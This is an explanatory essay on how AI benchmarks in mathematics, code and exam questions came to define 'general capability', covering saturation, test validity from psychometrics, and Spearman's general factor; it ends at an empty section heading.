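# How the choice of benchmark domains shapes what counts as general AI capability

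## What an AI benchmark is, and why many test mathematics, code and exam questions

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and regulators treat those scores as a measure of how far the technology has advanced. Claims that a system is "generally capable" are usually based on a handful of these scores. For most of the 2020s, those scores came largely from tests of mathematics, programming and exam questions, although most people do other kinds of work. Researchers chose these subjects partly because they seemed to reveal something about intelligence, and partly because the answers are easy to mark.

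### Terms

An item is a single question or task within a test. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic. One of its items is roughly this: Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so how many does each person get? The answer is six. A test's domain is the class of tasks from which it draws its items. GSM8K's domain is arithmetic word problems; programming and nursing are much larger domains. Psychologists say a test has content validity when its items represent its domain well.

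A battery is a set of tests whose results people read together. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one called the Intelligence Index. The version it announced in October (Artificial Analysis, 2026) combines nine tests into one number per model.

A construct is the quality that a test's makers want to measure, such as "reasoning" or "general capability". Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) borrow the term from psychology in *Position* and point out that nobody can observe a construct directly. Inferring a construct from a score therefore always needs an argument. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues give the example of a puzzle site that times players on a sudoku and tells them they are smarter than 95% of CEOs. The site does measure how fast they solve the puzzle, but that speed may not measure smartness. The same researchers led a review of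 more than 400 AI benchmarks and found that about half of the papers didn't clearly define what the benchmark was meant to measure, which makes claims based on the scores hard to check.

A task is verifiable if a program can easily check the result. The cookie problem qualifies because the program only has to compare the last number in the model's answer with 6. A letter of condolence doesn't qualify, because someone has to read it and two readers may disagree about how good it is.

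A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. For example, five leading models of 2025 scored between 98.2% and 99.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

### How the usual tests came about

By 2020 language models had caught up with people on the standard tests of language understanding, in one case within a year of the test's release. In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) took this as a sign that the tests were missing something, and built a benchmark from subjects that people study. MMLU has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice papers for the Graduate Record Examination (an entrance test for American graduate schools) and the US medical licensing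 exam. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of the time, scored 43.9%. Guessing would score 25%, and the researchers estimated that experts would score about 90%. Nine of GPT-3's ten worst subjects relied heavily on mathematics or calculation.

Several of the same researchers then built a test of that weakness. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, and the models they tried solved between 3.0% and 6.9%. Extending the trend, they estimated that a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to reach 40%. GPT-3 had about 10^11. They concluded that progress would need new algorithms. Four years later, MATH-500, which is drawn from this dataset, could no longer distinguish the best models. GSM8K followed in October 2021 with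 8,500 much easier problems. Its makers thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all, but the largest models of the day still did badly.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems written by hand. The model writes a short Python function from a description, and unit tests, which are small programs, run the function and check its output. Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, solved 28.8% of the problems at the first attempt, and GPT-3 solved none. Real programming rarely looks like this, and two years later *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested models on working software. It used 2,294 bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. The model received the project's whole codebase and had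 to make changes that passed the project's own tests. The best model resolved 1.96% of the reports and requests.

GPQA, released a month after SWE-bench, returned to the exam format with 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not help. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), specialists in the right field answer 65% correctly, while skilled outsiders reach only 34% after half an hour or more online. GPT-4 scored 39% on the "Diamond" subset, the hardest 198 questions.

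### What has worn out, and what replaced it

By 2025, the five best scores on GPQA Diamond ranged from 82.9% to 87.7%. Leading models have passed 87% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, according to Stanford University's annual survey of AI, as reported in VentureBeat's *Frontier models are failing one in three production attempts*. HumanEval is now a standard example of a saturated test.

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure benchmark saturation. They divide the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models by the standard error of that gap (roughly the difference that chance alone would produce), and call the result R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and close to 0 when it is large. On MATH-500, the gap is 1.0 point and the standard error is 3.4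 points, so R is about 0.3 and the index is 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more.

That count of 29 depends on how the researchers compute the standard error. To keep very large tests from dominating the comparison, they treat each test as if it had only the square root of its real number of items, about 22 for MATH-500. With all 500 items, the index for MATH-500 falls to roughly 0.14, which they would label "low". The order of the benchmarks, from most to least saturated, hardly changes between the two settings. The ranking is therefore good evidence, but the finding that "nearly half are saturated" mostly reflects how the researchers chose to define saturation.

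In 2024, OpenAI had engineers clean up SWE-bench into a set of 500 problems, SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard figure in model announcements. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI explained why it had stopped reporting the score, for which the record was then 80.9%. Its engineers had audited 138 problems that one of its models often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one, the hidden tests require a function name that the task description never mentions, so an otherwise correct fix fails. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. Leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% on its public problems in eight months. OpenAI then estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those problems were also broken, and withdrew its recommendation.

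Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, which describes the firm's methods, now lists GPQA Diamond, MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro under "Legacy Evaluations". The tests that replaced them in 2025 and 2026 mostly give a model a long job and a set of tools. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 research tasks that the model carries out by typing commands at a computer terminal. FrontierCode 2.0 assesses whether the person in charge of a software project would accept the model's change. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, models can work alone for weeks to rebuild entire programs, and the best had reached 56% as of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026). Epoch's EBR-bench has models play the same complicated board game repeatedly to test whether they learn from experience, and Epoch saw little evidence that they did.

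Test makers have also become more secretive. Private questions or held-out answers now account for 60% of the Intelligence Index. This should make it harder for answers to leak into training data, though it may not slow saturation, since Akhtar and colleagues found private benchmarks about as worn as public ones. (They had only four private ones to look at.)

The format has changed more than the subjects have. The new Intelligence Index gives 25% of the weight to each of four categories: coding, science, a "general" category of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, and what the firm calls knowledge work.

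### Why these subjects

A research group that wants to test models on nursing first has to decide what counts as a right answer, and much of nursing, such as calming a frightened patient or judging when to wake the doctor, has no answer key. Competition mathematics problems come with answers that are easy to check. Each problem in the MATH benchmark has a single final answer, and a few formatting rules are enough to count 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer.

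Next, someone has to mark the responses. The nursing group needs nurses to read them, and has to pay those nurses again for every new model. A program can mark MATH or HumanEval for almost nothing, as often as anyone likes. Benchmark builders have said openly that ease of marking matters to them. Hendrycks and colleagues made MMLU multiple-choice because free text is notoriously hard to evaluate. Jimenez and colleagues wrote that tasks must be hard enough to stump existing models but have solutions that are easy to verify, and that code appealed to them for this reason.

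The group then needs material to build the test from. A public archive holds decades of competition problems, exam boards and publishers put practice questions online, and GitHub holds millions of bug reports alongside the changes that fixed them. Jimenez and colleagues started with about 90,000 such changes and filtered them automatically. Hospitals don't publish a comparable record of good nursing.

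A last reason, inferred from who builds these tests, is that computer scientists can write programming problems and spot bad ones themselves, but would have to hire experts to do the same for nursing. Some benchmarks do use outside experts. GPQA relied on recruited specialists, and OpenAI has experts write and grade the tasks in GDPval, its test of professional work, though it calls this approach "resource-intensive".

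Benchmark builders had reasons beyond convenience for choosing mathematics. Hendrycks and colleagues argued that competition problems require general problem-solving, because a person has to choose among many possible approaches and chain several together. They also valued mathematics for its use across the sciences. They may be right about what the problems measure, but they could act on that claim because answer keys for mathematics are easy to produce. People who would make a similar claim about negotiation or teaching had no such key.

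### From answer key to training signal

An answer key can be used to train a model as well as to test it. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. This method is usually called reinforcement learning, and the result of each check is the reward. No human has to read the attempts, so a model can make millions of them. As scores rise, the benchmark saturates, and its builders look for something harder, which they tend to find in domains where answer keys exist.

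An early version of the idea came with GSM8K itself. Cobbe and colleagues had one model write 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled every solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, a "verifier", to predict those labels. For each new problem, the first model wrote another 100 solutions, and the verifier picked the one it rated highest. This improved performance about as much as making the model 30 times bigger. It was not strictly reinforcement learning, because the labels were used to train the verifier and not the model that solved the problems, but the answer key was already providing a training signal. The labels were imperfect, since a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct.

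Benchmarks often include training data as well as a test. MATH has 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing. SWE-bench came with 19,000 training examples from projects outside the test, so that nobody would train on the test itself.

The mechanism makes it likely that models improve fastest where people test them, and a jump from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months is consistent with that. Proving it would require an equally long run of scores from domains that nobody tests, and no such scores exist. There is also evidence against the simplest explanation, that laboratories just train towards the benchmarks they advertise. If they did, the benchmarks that appear most often in developers' reports should saturate soonest, but Akhtar and colleagues found practically no such link (a correlation of 0.05). All 60 of their benchmarks were established ones, however, so the result can't settle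 whether whole domains with automatic marking improve faster than domains without it.

Some of the rise in scores comes from memorization rather than skill, because the public archives that make tests easy to build also end up in training data. OpenAI probed one of its own models, one from Anthropic and one from Google, and got all three to reproduce details of SWE-bench Verified problems or their official fixes from memory, in some cases word for word.

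### Weights decide who is ahead

If models have become lopsided in this way, a ranking depends heavily on how much each domain counts. Take two imaginary models. Model A scores 90 on mathematics and code and 50 on social tasks, such as settling a dispute between colleagues. Model B scores 70 and 80. Let w be the share of the total that goes to mathematics and code. Then A is ahead when

90w + 50(1 − w) > 70w + 80(1 − w),

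which simplifies to 20w > 30(1 − w), and so to w > 0.6. With equal weights B wins by 75 to 70. Give mathematics and code three quarters of the total and A wins by 80 to 72.5. Neither model has changed.

The ranking depends on the difficulty of the items as well as the published weights. If a harder social test replaces the original, and A scores 30 on it and B scores 40, the gap on the social test shrinks from 30 points to 10. A then leads whenever mathematics and code get more than a third of the weight, and it wins the equal-weight comparison by 60 to 55. If instead the mathematics and code tests saturate, with both models scoring 98, and the original social scores stay the same, B leads whenever mathematics and code get less than 100% of the weight, because a test on which all models score the same can't affect their order.

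Rankings can be close enough for the choice of weights to matter. When the new Intelligence Index came out in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by 58 to 57. Giving each of the four components a quarter of the score is itself a choice, and unless the leader is ahead on every component, some other set of weights would put the second model first. Better marking and cleaner test items would make the component scores more trustworthy, but would not settle how much each should count. That depends on which tasks a system must do well to be fairly called "general", and people who build and use these tests give four quite different answers.

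## The view that a score speaks only for the tasks it samples

The most cautious of these answers is that a benchmark score records what a model did on certain items, and supports conclusions about other tasks only as far as those items fairly represent them. On this view, a model that does well on competition mathematics has shown that it is good at competition mathematics, but showing that it can also plan a budget or reason well in general requires separate evidence.

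A spelling test shows the appeal of this view. Suppose a school teaches 5,000 words, and a teacher tests a pupil on 100 of them chosen at random. If the pupil spells 80 correctly, the best estimate is that the pupil can spell about 80% of the full list. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points, so the true figure very probably lies between 72% and 88%. The teacher needs only a word list and a random sample for this, not a theory of memory or intelligence. But the result is poor evidence that the pupil can write a good letter, because the test covered only spelling.

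The teacher's method is also the classic way to show content validity. Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* that a tester ordinarily establishes it by defining a "universe" of items and sampling from it systematically. If that universe is what people care about, they need no evidence beyond the sample.

### How test makers check content

Few domains are finished lists of words, so test makers usually have to define the domain first. For a learner driver theory test, they decide what a driver should know, then write a blueprint that fixes how many items each part of the domain gets. A 50-item test might have 15 items on signs and signals, 15 on junctions and right of way, 10 on speed and stopping distances, 5 on darkness and bad weather, and 5 on what to do after a collision. Once the blueprint is set, they write the items and ask experts to rate them.

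In 1975 the industrial psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed a way to count the experts' votes. Each expert says whether the knowledge or skill behind an item is essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. If N experts vote and n of them choose "essential", the content validity ratio is

CVR = (n − N/2) / (N/2).

The ratio runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when exactly half the panel votes "essential". If eight of ten experts vote this way, the ratio is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6. Lawshe also published minimum values, meant to exclude agreement that could easily arise by chance. The minimum for ten experts was 0.62, so this item would need a ninth vote to pass, which would raise its ratio to 0.8.

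Experts can rate only the items they are given, so the ratio can't show what a test leaves out. Every item on a driving test could score a perfect 1 even if none covered driving at night. To find such a gap, someone has to compare the whole set of items with the blueprint.

The missing night driving is an example of construct underrepresentation, which occurs when a test leaves out important parts of what it claims to measure. *Validity*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a "reasoning" benchmark made up entirely of arithmetic word problems, with no causal, analogical or spatial reasoning. A test can also include a topic but give it too little weight. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an analysis of 20 question-answering datasets, several of which had too many questions about men and about Western places. A high score on such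 a test is weaker evidence of knowledge about the world than the test's label suggests.

A test can also measure things it shouldn't. If the questions on a written driving test are long and convoluted, weak readers may fail even when they know the rules. Psychologists use the term construct-irrelevant variance for differences in scores that come from something other than what the test is meant to measure. Many language models choose certain positions in a list of answers, such as option A, more often than others, and gain points when the right answer is there. Others do better or worse when the same question is formatted differently.

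### Is content evidence a kind of validity?

Cronbach and Meehl allowed content validity as evidence only when the tester cares about the behaviour in the test itself and people accept the universe of items "as defining the variable to be measured". In their example, an employer who tests applicants with wooden blocks wants to know whether the score predicts good work, not whether a worker can manipulate blocks. The employer can check the prediction by comparing scores with later performance.

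Anxiety has no defined set of tasks for a test to sample. Cronbach and Meehl give an invented example in which a test correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to show how well the test predicts sweating. But if the tester says that the test measures proneness to anxiety, a critic can reply that it might measure academic ambition instead. The tester then needs more evidence, such as a correlation with how tense the students' friends say they are, and little or no correlation with the students' career aims. Cronbach and Meehl called this work construct validation, and thought it necessary whenever no set of tasks or outside criterion fully defines the quality being measured. General capability in AI is clearly such a quality.

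Robert Guion, an industrial psychologist, went further in *Content Validity: The Source of My Discontent* (1977). He argued that validity concerns what people infer from scores, while content is a feature of the test before anyone has taken it. A driving test can cover its blueprint perfectly and still produce worthless scores if the answer key is wrong. Guion thought content sampling was a good way to build a test but should not be called a kind of validity. He allowed that some tests could be justified by their content alone, under strict conditions. The domain must consist of behaviour whose meaning people generally accept, have clear boundaries, and be relevant to the test's purpose. Qualified judges must agree that the test samples the domain adequately, and markers must be able to score the responses reliably.

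The distinction entered American employment rules a year later, when four federal bodies, including the Department of Justice and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, adopted the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). The guidelines apply when a test has an "adverse impact", which the agencies generally infer if one group's selection rate is below four fifths of the rate for the most successful group. An employer who wants to keep such a test normally has to show that it is valid, using any of three kinds of evidence. Criterion evidence shows that scores predict or correlate with job performance, content evidence shows that the test represents important parts of the job, and construct evidence shows that it measures a characteristic that matters for doing the job well.

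Section 14C, on *Technical standards for content validity studies*, limits the use of content evidence. An employer can't rely "solely or primarily" on it to defend a procedure used to draw conclusions about what goes on in applicants' minds. The section lists intelligence, aptitude, common sense, judgment, leadership and spatial ability among the traits for which a content strategy is "not appropriate". An employer hiring typists can therefore defend a typing test by showing that the job involves typing. If the employer also gives applicants number puzzles to measure their intelligence, it isn't enough to point out that intelligent people solve number puzzles. The employer may still use the puzzles, but needs a different kind of evidence to defend them.

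The reasoning behind section 14C of the guidelines fits AI well, even though the guidelines have nothing to do with it. People who go from a score on exam questions to a claim about "reasoning" are inferring something about mental processes, or whatever a language model has in their place, and the questions' resemblance to reasoning questions is content evidence for that inference.

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later combined the different kinds of validity into one. In his account, set out most fully in 1989 and again in 1995, validity is an overall judgment of how well evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of scores. Content is one source of evidence, and the two faults described above, underrepresentation and irrelevant variance, became the main threats to validity. The same test can then be valid for one interpretation and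 invalid for another, so whether a benchmark is valid depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score.

In *The Construct of Content Validity* (1998), Stephen Sireci accepted that nobody can validate a measure by its content alone. But he thought psychologists had become so wary of the term "content validity" that they risked neglecting the work it stood for, and he argued that every test still needs a clear domain and evidence that its items represent it. His position seems the most useful one for AI. A model may have memorized the answers, so a good sample of tasks doesn't prove that a score means what people say it means. Without a good sample, though, there is little reason to believe that it does.

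### From ImageNet to "everything"

The best-known version of the argument in AI is by Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a *Sesame Street* picture book in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that is supposed to contain everything in the world. After many rooms he finds a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

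The researchers criticised benchmarks that the field treats as milestones on the way to general AI. One was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Its main competition used 1,000 categories, about 120 of them breeds of dog, yet the field took progress on it as progress in machine vision as a whole. Another was GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a set of nine English-language tasks. They argued that every dataset, however large, is finite and was collected by particular people at a particular time for some purpose. They wanted the field to keep using benchmarks, but for well-defined tasks, and to stop treating a high score as a step towards a system that can do anything.

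Put together with the older work on testing, the argument runs as follows:

1. A benchmark score records how a model did on particular items under a particular marking rule.
2. A conclusion about other tasks needs either items that fairly sample those tasks, or separate evidence that models which succeed on the items also succeed on the tasks.
3. Nobody has defined the domain of "general" tasks and sampled from it. The makers of the usual benchmarks chose items in large part because they were available and easy to mark.
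4. Separate evidence that success carries over to the rest of the domain is thin.
5. So the usual scores support claims about exam questions, competition problems and code, but not yet the claim that a system is generally capable.

The step about thin evidence is the most open to challenge because it describes the current state of research and could become false. The step about how people choose items is also a factual claim, and the review that found many benchmarks without a clear definition also examined how items are chosen.

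### How 445 benchmarks chose their items

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, began with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, starting in 2018 or 2020 depending on the conference. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model cut them to 522. The researchers had checked the model's decisions against human labels on a sample of 50. Twenty-nine expert reviewers then reviewed the 522 by hand, kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a long list of questions about each.

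Most of the articles (78.2%) offered a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so about 41% of the benchmarks had a definition that most people in the field would accept. A maker of driving tests would write a blueprint at this stage.

In 12.3% of cases the researchers relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking items from whatever datasets were at hand, and in another 27.0% they relied on it in part. Only 17.1% used any random sampling from a defined space of tasks, the method that made the spelling test easy to interpret. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

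Choosing tasks for convenience can distort what a benchmark measures, even in a narrow domain. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition that AI developers often use as a benchmark, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that results on those problems alone wouldn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which have been difficult for language models. The benchmark therefore leaves out part of the construct "mathematical problem-solving" because of a rule designed for high-school students.

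Just over half of the articles (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to measure, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models.

These percentages are less precise than they look. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers independently, and their agreement, corrected for chance, averaged a moderate 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also judged only what the articles reported, and a team may have sampled carefully without writing much about it. Still, errors of this size are very unlikely to turn 17.1% into a majority.

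Branford and Kraft conclude from the review that the lack of validity makes many benchmarks "largely useless" and misleading. This seems too strong. A claim based on a score is unsupported without an argument for validity, but the score may still be good evidence for a narrower claim that nobody made.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start with the claim someone wants to make and ask what evidence it would take. The claim may be about a criterion, their term for something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the questions in a certain linear algebra textbook, or about a construct, such as mathematical reasoning. They then ask whether the claim is about the same thing the test measured and, if not, whether getting from the measurement to the claim relies on a construct. A claim needs more evidence the further it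 goes beyond what the test measured.

Their running example is a model that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. One person concludes that the model can also answer textbook linear algebra questions, and another that it has reached the level of a human expert in mathematical reasoning. The researchers consider the textbook claim reasonable because they think olympiad problems often involve such techniques. The claim about reasoning needs far more support, because human reasoning includes common sense, adaptability and an awareness of one's own thinking, and olympiad results provide little evidence of any of these.

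Even the modest claim, that a model which solves olympiad problems can also do linear algebra, gets little support from the content of the test. The olympiad covers school-level algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, and its organizers avoid problems that need university courses such as linear algebra. The inference is tempting mostly because a person who can solve olympiad problems would pick up linear algebra quickly. But anyone can check the modest claim in an afternoon by giving the model a linear algebra textbook, while there is no equivalent check for "human-expert-level reasoning".

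Salaudeen and colleagues complain that critics of benchmarks often stop after showing that a test doesn't measure what its makers intended. Accuracy on olympiad problems may be a poor measure of reasoning and still support a well-chosen narrower claim. This is Messick's point that validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, and it makes the content view much more practical because people can keep using the benchmarks they have.

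### What the items demand

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) looks closely at benchmark items, on a large scale, to find out what a model needs to solve them, which none of the work above did. They call their method ADeLe, and *Nature* published a version of the work in April 2026.

The method rates every item on 18 scales from 0 to "5+". Eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension or understanding other minds. Five are for knowledge, for instance of the natural sciences or of everyday life. The last two are for how unusual the item is and how long it would take a competent person. The classic psychology puzzle that asks where Sally will look for her marble after Anne has moved it without Sally knowing might rate 4 on understanding other minds and 0 on reasoning about quantities.

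In the preprint, OpenAI's GPT-4o rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, following written instructions with three example items for every level. Five people rated a sample and then settled on a consensus. The average agreement between that consensus and GPT-4o's ratings was 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

The scales for time and unusualness are meant to detect construct-irrelevant variance. If a test-maker puts ten simple sums into one item and gives credit only when all ten are right, a model that gets 98% of single sums right will solve about 82% of such items (0.98^10, assuming independent errors), even though the sums are no harder. Unusual items are less likely to have appeared in the training data, so a model that does well only on familiar items may have memorized them.

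Once the items have ratings, the researchers can estimate a model's ability on a scale. They define ability as the level at which the model succeeds half the time, using only items on which no other demand is higher. For knowledge of the natural sciences, Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 and got 62% of the relevant items right. Adding 500 copies of each of the hardest items would lower the percentage to below 40 but leave the ability estimate at 4.3. This shows that a percentage score depends on which items happen to be included.

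The same ratings can describe a benchmark. Zhou and colleagues found that most of the 20 benchmarks required neither understanding other minds nor spatial reasoning. A set of civil service exam questions, meant to test logical reasoning, also demanded a good deal of almost every other ability. The items in benchmarks of reasoning about time were so similar in difficulty that they could hardly separate a good model from a very good one.

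In a later summary, the ADeLe Team compared what 14 benchmarks were supposed to measure with what they did measure. SciBench, a set of university science problems, had the highest validity score, at 40%. Nine scored 0%, including benchmarks taken from the SAT and the LSAT, the American entrance exams for college and law school. The percentages are consistent with taking all the abilities that a benchmark was supposed to measure or did measure, and calculating the share that were both.

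The preprint's test is strict. It treats a benchmark as sensitive to an ability only if the items cover a wide range of levels, so 0% doesn't mean that the LSAT involves no reasoning. A benchmark also loses marks for every ability it measures but doesn't claim to measure, and real tasks nearly always mix abilities. A lawyer, for example, has to read and understand documents before she can reason about them. The content of an item that mixes abilities may therefore represent legal work better than that of an item that tests only one. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) gives the finding as "Current AI benchmarks do not measure what they claim to measure". The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that a benchmark's label is a poor guide to the abilities its items require.

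Benchmark labels cause confusion. According to Microsoft's blog post on *ADeLe*, the same model can score above 90% on some tests of "reasoning" and below 15% on others, because the tests require very different amounts of reasoning. Two researchers could pick different tests and publish opposite conclusions about whether AI can reason.

The ADeLe results also weaken the case for the content view. Zhou and colleagues used the ratings to predict which items a model would get right. They measured how often the method gave a higher chance of success to an item the model solved than to one it didn't, so random guessing would give 0.5. The average over 15 models was 0.84 for new items from familiar tasks, 0.81 for new tasks, and 0.75 for entirely new benchmarks. Predictions got worse as tasks moved further from the sample, as supporters of the content view would expect, but even 0.75 is well above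 chance. A benchmark score can therefore support some conclusions about unsampled tasks, provided that someone has worked out what they have in common with the sampled ones.

It is uncertain how far this generalizes, because predicting one exam score from another is very different from predicting how a model would handle a grieving customer. All 20 benchmarks contained text-only questions of the sort AI researchers like to publish, and only about 300 items could be used to estimate how well models understand other people.

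### When there is no domain to sample

The main objection to the content view is that it sets a standard nobody can meet. The driving examiner can list what drivers should know, but nobody can list what a generally capable system should be able to do. Without that list, nobody can write a blueprint for the test, and it makes no sense to complain that benchmarks don't represent a domain with no defined boundaries. Zhou and colleagues accept the premise in the supplement to their *Nature* article, where they write that people use general-purpose models for so many things that no fixed benchmark can represent them all, and nobody could test the complete set.

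Defenders of the content view can accept all of this. They would say that a claim about a domain nobody can describe is faulty and should be replaced with a narrower one. A developer could report that a model's code changes passed the hidden tests on 80% of a public set of repair tasks from software projects, instead of announcing that the model has "human-level coding ability". A hospital could learn that a model answers licensing-exam questions well, but that nobody has tested it on notes from the hospital's own wards. These claims are less exciting, but readers can understand and check them.

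The reply works as a rule for honest reporting but is less satisfactory for people who have to make decisions. Cronbach and Meehl had already noticed that a counselor must often predict how someone will behave in situations no study has covered, and has to rely on a broader idea such as anxiety to do it. A company that buys an AI system is in the same position, because its staff will use the system for things nobody thought of when they signed the contract. Telling the company that the score applies only to repair jobs is correct but doesn't help it much.

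There is also no natural point at which to stop narrowing the set of tasks a score covers. Two repair jobs from the same project differ in some ways, and anyone who treats one as evidence about the other assumes that the differences don't matter. Everyone who uses a test makes some assumption like this. The content view is strongest where people agree on which tasks belong together, as they do with spelling words. Where people don't agree, some researchers try to define the domain themselves, using a catalogue of human mental abilities or a survey of the work people do. The English psychologist Charles Spearman argued, more radically, that the choice of items hardly matters, because almost any varied set of mental tests measures the same general ability.

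## The view that one general factor makes the choice of tasks unimportant

If Spearman was right, most complaints about the choice of benchmark subjects are weak. A test of general capability would only have to measure an ability that affects performance on almost everything, rather than cover its domain the way a driving test does. A hard mathematics test might measure that ability as well as a test of nursing would.

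Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, distinguishes two views of a test. Some people treat it as a sample and want its items to represent every side of a quality. Others treat it as an instrument and want the quality to cause the score, as the length of a table causes the reading on a ruler in Federiakin's example. The causal approach doesn't require a list of everything a capable system should be able to do, but its supporters have to show that the quality they have in mind causes the score, rather than something else.

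### What Spearman found

In 1904, Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared the school results of about two dozen boys at a preparatory school. He also had ratings of their musical talent, and he tested how well they could tell apart two nearly identical tones. The correlations, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, came out like this:

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
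|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

All 15 correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. The result could have been different, because time spent on Greek leaves less time for the piano. Möbius, a well-known psychiatrist of the time, had also argued over 331 pages that mathematics is an entirely separate faculty.

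Spearman also noticed that the numbers almost always fall as one reads down or to the right. One shared ability would produce this order. Suppose each subject i correlates with the shared ability to the degree a_i, and two subjects have nothing else in common. Then the correlation between them is the product

r_ij = a_i × a_j.

Dividing each other subject's correlation with classics by its correlation with French should therefore always give the same ratio. The ratios are 1.16 for English, 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for pitch and 1.11 for music, which are close for so few boys.

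School marks and hearing tests contain errors, which weaken the correlation between them. Spearman corrected for this by dividing the observed correlation by √(r_pp × r_qq), where r_pp and r_qq are the correlations between repeated measurements of each quality. To check the method, he had a man and a woman shoot repeatedly at the same series of numbered bands on a target. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at 0.52, while his own rounds correlated with each other at 0.74 and hers at 0.36. The correction gives 0.52/√(0.74 × 0.36), or 1.00, which is the expected result because both were aiming at the same bands.

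After correction, Spearman put the correlation with general intelligence at 0.99 for classics, 0.86 for mathematics, 0.70 for music and 0.44 for judging weights. Squaring each correlation gives the share of the variation that general intelligence accounts for, which was 74% for mathematics. He concluded that when two intellectual activities are at all dissimilar, they correlate only because both draw on a common "Function". Closely related subjects can share something extra. When he compared two Latin marks and two French ones, about 26% of what each pair had in common was specific to that language.

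Spearman's evidence was thin by modern standards. In one case his correction gave a correlation of 1.04, which is impossible, and he averaged it with the 0.96 from another formula to get exactly 1. But studies with much larger samples have since also found positive correlations.

### Extracting a first component

A general factor is a single dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation among test scores. A simple way to look for one is to extract the first principal component, the weighted total of scores that varies most across test-takers.

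First, rescale every test so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. With K tests the total variance is then K. Next, find the weights that give the weighted total the largest variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. If all pairs of tests correlate at the same positive r, the best weights are equal, at 1/√K each. The variance of the total is then 1 + (K − 1)r, and its share of all the variance is

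(1 + (K − 1)r) / K.

If five tests all correlate with one another at 0.82, the first principal component explains (1 + 4 × 0.82)/5 = 4.28/5, or about 86%, of the variance. The other four components have eigenvalues of 0.18 each and together explain the remaining 14%. If ten tests all correlate at 0.3, the first component explains only 37%.

The 86% is calculated entirely from the correlations, so it adds no information to them and can't be used to tell what caused them. Researchers who want to separate what tests share from what is specific to each usually use factor analysis, a related method that models only the shared part. A test's correlation with the resulting factor is called its loading, and the a_i in Spearman's product rule are loadings.

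### The indifference of the indicator

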